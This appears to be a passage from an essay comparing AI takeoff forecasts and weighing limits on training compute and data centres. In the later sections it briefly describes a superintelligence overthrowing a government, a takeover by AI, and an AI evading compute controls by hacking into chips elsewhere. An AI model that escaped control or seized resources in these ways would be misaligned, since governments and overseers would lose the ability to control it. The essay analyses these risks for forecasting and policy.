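The best-known numerical model of takeoff is Davidson's, built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023. It measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of it. Davidson guessed that getting from the first to the second would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which is physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. He thought anything from ten to a hundred million times was plausible.

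The calculation divides the gap in effective compute by the speed at which effective compute grows. A 10,000-fold gap is four orders of magnitude, so if effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude each year, takeoff lasts eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully raised this to twelve years, and including research done by AI cut it to five. Running the model many times with different inputs gave a median of about three years, with a tenth of runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median date for AGI was 2043, and Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI.

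Davidson's framework assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up existing approaches, so it can't test Byrnes's claim. But it does support one part of his reasoning, that a low training requirement makes takeoff faster. The gap can't be larger than the total computing that AGI requires, and when that total is small, developers can cross the gap by using more of the world's existing chips.

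Newer models forecast when AI research will be automated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the model it simplifies. If computing and methods keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032.

The larger model belongs to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a simple version. It starts with coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The time until AI can replace a company's programmers is then

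doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the present uplift at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at five months. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of spring 2028. But the present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found it was between 1.04 and 1.2. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives a forecast of autumn 2027, and 1.2 gives spring 2029.

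In November the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

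Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4% in even the group's most aggressive forecast. All the forecasters now expect that an AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations mostly point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

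*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research group Forethought, estimates how far such a loop would run. It gives about a 60% chance that AI improving its own software, even on the same chips, would compress more than three years of recent progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives only a 10–20% chance that a software loop of this kind will produce about ten years of progress in six months at some point in the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such a speedup above 50%. He also expects faster research to remove weaknesses such as poor sample efficiency. If he is right, language models or their immediate successors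 would find the methods that Byrnes thinks they lack.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has moved towards Kokotajlo. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI has succeeded most in mathematics at persistent search and at connecting known ideas, and that AI companies value this kind of work because they care whether a method performs well, not whether it deepens understanding. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas already in circulation. If similar combinations remain overlooked today, automated search raises *h* as well as shortening the route through language models.

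Even Christiano, long the leading advocate of gradual takeoff, now estimates a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

| Forecast | Event or period | Current figure |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy (2023) | From 20% to 100% of cognitive work | Median of 3 years |
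| METR's eight-parameter model | Over 99% of AI research automated | Median of late 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | All white-collar work automatable | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forethought's paper | Over 3 years of progress in under 1, once AI runs software research | About 60% |
| Patel's essay | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano, in Patel's interview | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
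| Erdil, in Patel's debate | Explosive software-only progress | 10–20% within three years |

These forecasts mostly bear on *h′* and *s′*. None of them estimates how much work would follow a first result from a different design.

Expert surveys are harder to use. According to *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026), a self-published analysis, the median answer shifts by about seventy years when the question is about automating all occupations instead of all cognitive tasks. Experts may think a machine could do a job long before it takes the job over, but a shift that large suggests that many of them don't have a settled forecast. A survey that asks only for a date also can't supply *s*. It would be more useful to ask both neuroscientists and AI researchers how long the gap would be after a new design's first impressive result.

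### Signs to watch for

Different observations bear on different inputs:

| Observation | Effect |
|---|---|
| A language model runs a growing business for a year and sets its own goals | Lowers *q* |
| Language models keep improving where software can check the answer but stall elsewhere | Raises *q* |
| A brain-inspired system beats an ordinary network of equal size, and outsiders trace the gain to the part copied from the brain | Raises *h* |
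| Engineers turn a theory of the cortex into useful software | Raises *h* |
| A new design first impresses people while running on a few chips | Raises *s* |
| A new design first impresses people on a giant cluster, or as an addition to a language model | Lowers *s* |

A single observation could change *q* considerably. Suppose a forecaster sets *q* at 0.5 and then sees a language model run a business unaided for a year. If that was four times as likely to happen if language models can reach superintelligence as if they can't, *q* falls to 0.2.

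The observations about *s* would come late, because the two years will have begun by the time a new design impresses anyone. We can gather evidence about *q* and *h* for much longer, so it is more useful for planning, even though *s* had the largest effect in the 2036 example.

More investment in alternatives to language models is ambiguous evidence about a fast takeoff. It makes the discovery of a working AGI design more likely, but it also makes it more likely that someone will notice and use a weak version early. The lack of impressive results from brain-inspired systems is very weak evidence either way, since both Byrnes and his critics would expect it at this stage.

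### Mistakes with dates and durations

The easiest mistake is to treat the discovery date as known. The middle of Byrnes's range is mid-2040, but he calls the range a guess and says nobody knows. If discovery is equally likely at any point in that range, a government that plans to finish its preparations by mid-2040 has a 50% chance of being too late.

Mixing up starting points can distort the forecast as much as a wrong probability. Suppose the 5 to 25 years ended when researchers understood the brain's method, and the first impressive result took another five years of engineering. The range for that result would become mid-2035 to mid-2055, *h* for the end of 2036 would fall from 0.33 to 0.08, and the product would fall from 0.28 to 0.06. Davidson's three years and Byrnes's two years also can't be compared directly, because Davidson's begin with AI that can already do a fifth of all cognitive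 work.

Forecasts also differ in their end points. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes among the possible end points a system with certain abilities, an effect on the physical world, the moment after which human decisions no longer matter, and a visible takeover by AI. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

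Many of the shortest forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The AI Futures Project adopted that condition explicitly in August, and Christiano's one-in-three estimate assumes it too. Anyone who expects governments or companies to intervene would need to lower these numbers.

The November forecasts aren't independent, either. Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment the biggest reason they changed their view, and Patel cites it too. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the same assessment for a simple extrapolation in which superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds. Several forecasters reacting to one partly redacted study of one company provide much less evidence than several separate studies would.

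Their recent record is another reason for caution. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group judged that reality was moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. By November it thought the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. It is sensible to revise a forecast when evidence arrives, but the latest dates will probably change again.

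### Rules for large data centres

Many proposals for controlling AI would limit the size of training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a draft international agreement that would set the maximum at 10²⁴ FLOP. If Byrnes's guess is right, training a human-level system would take a fiftieth of that, so a developer could build one without exceeding the limit. The lifetime anchor, calculated with Carlsmith's central figure, is equal to the limit. The agreement would block a design that needed the 10²⁷ FLOP in Cotra's adjusted estimate, at least until researchers made the design a thousand times more efficient.

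Byrnes therefore expects rules of this kind to do little good. He thinks progress toward AGI currently comes from researchers who test small models and publish the results, and he sees almost no chance that governments will restrict that work. He notes that when the United States limited exports of an algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway and the courts found the limits unconstitutional. He also worries that campaigns against language models will build support for the people trying to replace them, many of whom describe their work as safer or more controllable. He expects modest benefits from other measures, such as assuring companies that they can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.

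His inference depends on the chance that the first successful system trains on hardware too small to track, which *q*, *h* and *s* don't include. If that chance is 30%, the estimate close to Byrnes gives 0.28 × 0.3, or about 0.08, for a sudden takeoff that data-centre rules would miss. The other 0.20 would involve hardware that regulators could find. Greenblatt expects the first success to come from an inefficient version on a large cluster, which is a reason to put the chance below 30%. On the sceptic's numbers, nearly all the risk of a fast takeoff comes from language models, which the rules would cover.

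Large data centres would also matter after training. Even if each of the million copies that Byrnes imagines needed only one gaming card to think at human speed, together they would need the equivalent of about 83,000 H100s, and more if they ran faster. A government that controlled the large clusters might keep a basement system small for a while. Byrnes answers that a superintelligence could steal computing power by hacking into chips elsewhere, so this protection would depend on how well the owners had secured those chips.

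Forethought's notes add an argument for limits on training runs. Many past improvements in methods helped mainly because runs were growing, so a limit would also slow gains in efficiency. Supporters of strict research bans often assume faster progress, with better methods cutting the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, which would soon undermine any fixed limit. In the notes, the estimated gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2025 is about 21,400-fold at the scales developers actually used, but only 155-fold for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The second figure implies a doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. If a design needed a thousand times the computing a limit allowed, the limit would hold it back for nearly eleven years at the slower rate, compared with about six at the faster one.

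That average obscures the case Byrnes is worried about, a large gain from one new design. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the transformer. A limit on training runs may hold for years against gradual improvement and then fail as soon as someone finds a much better method.

The opposite policy is to let developers keep building larger systems while governments try to slow research on methods. Under *AI 2040*, a plan of this kind from the AI Futures Project, training runs could grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. But Forethought points out that large runs make improvements easier to spot. If nobody had discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would stand out today, because at current scales it might beat the older networks a hundredfold, compared with a thousandfold for a well-built one. A brain-like design might stand out in the same way, and the data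 centres built in the meantime could run many copies of it at once. Limiting the total stock of chips would reduce the number of copies, even if it didn't delay the discovery.
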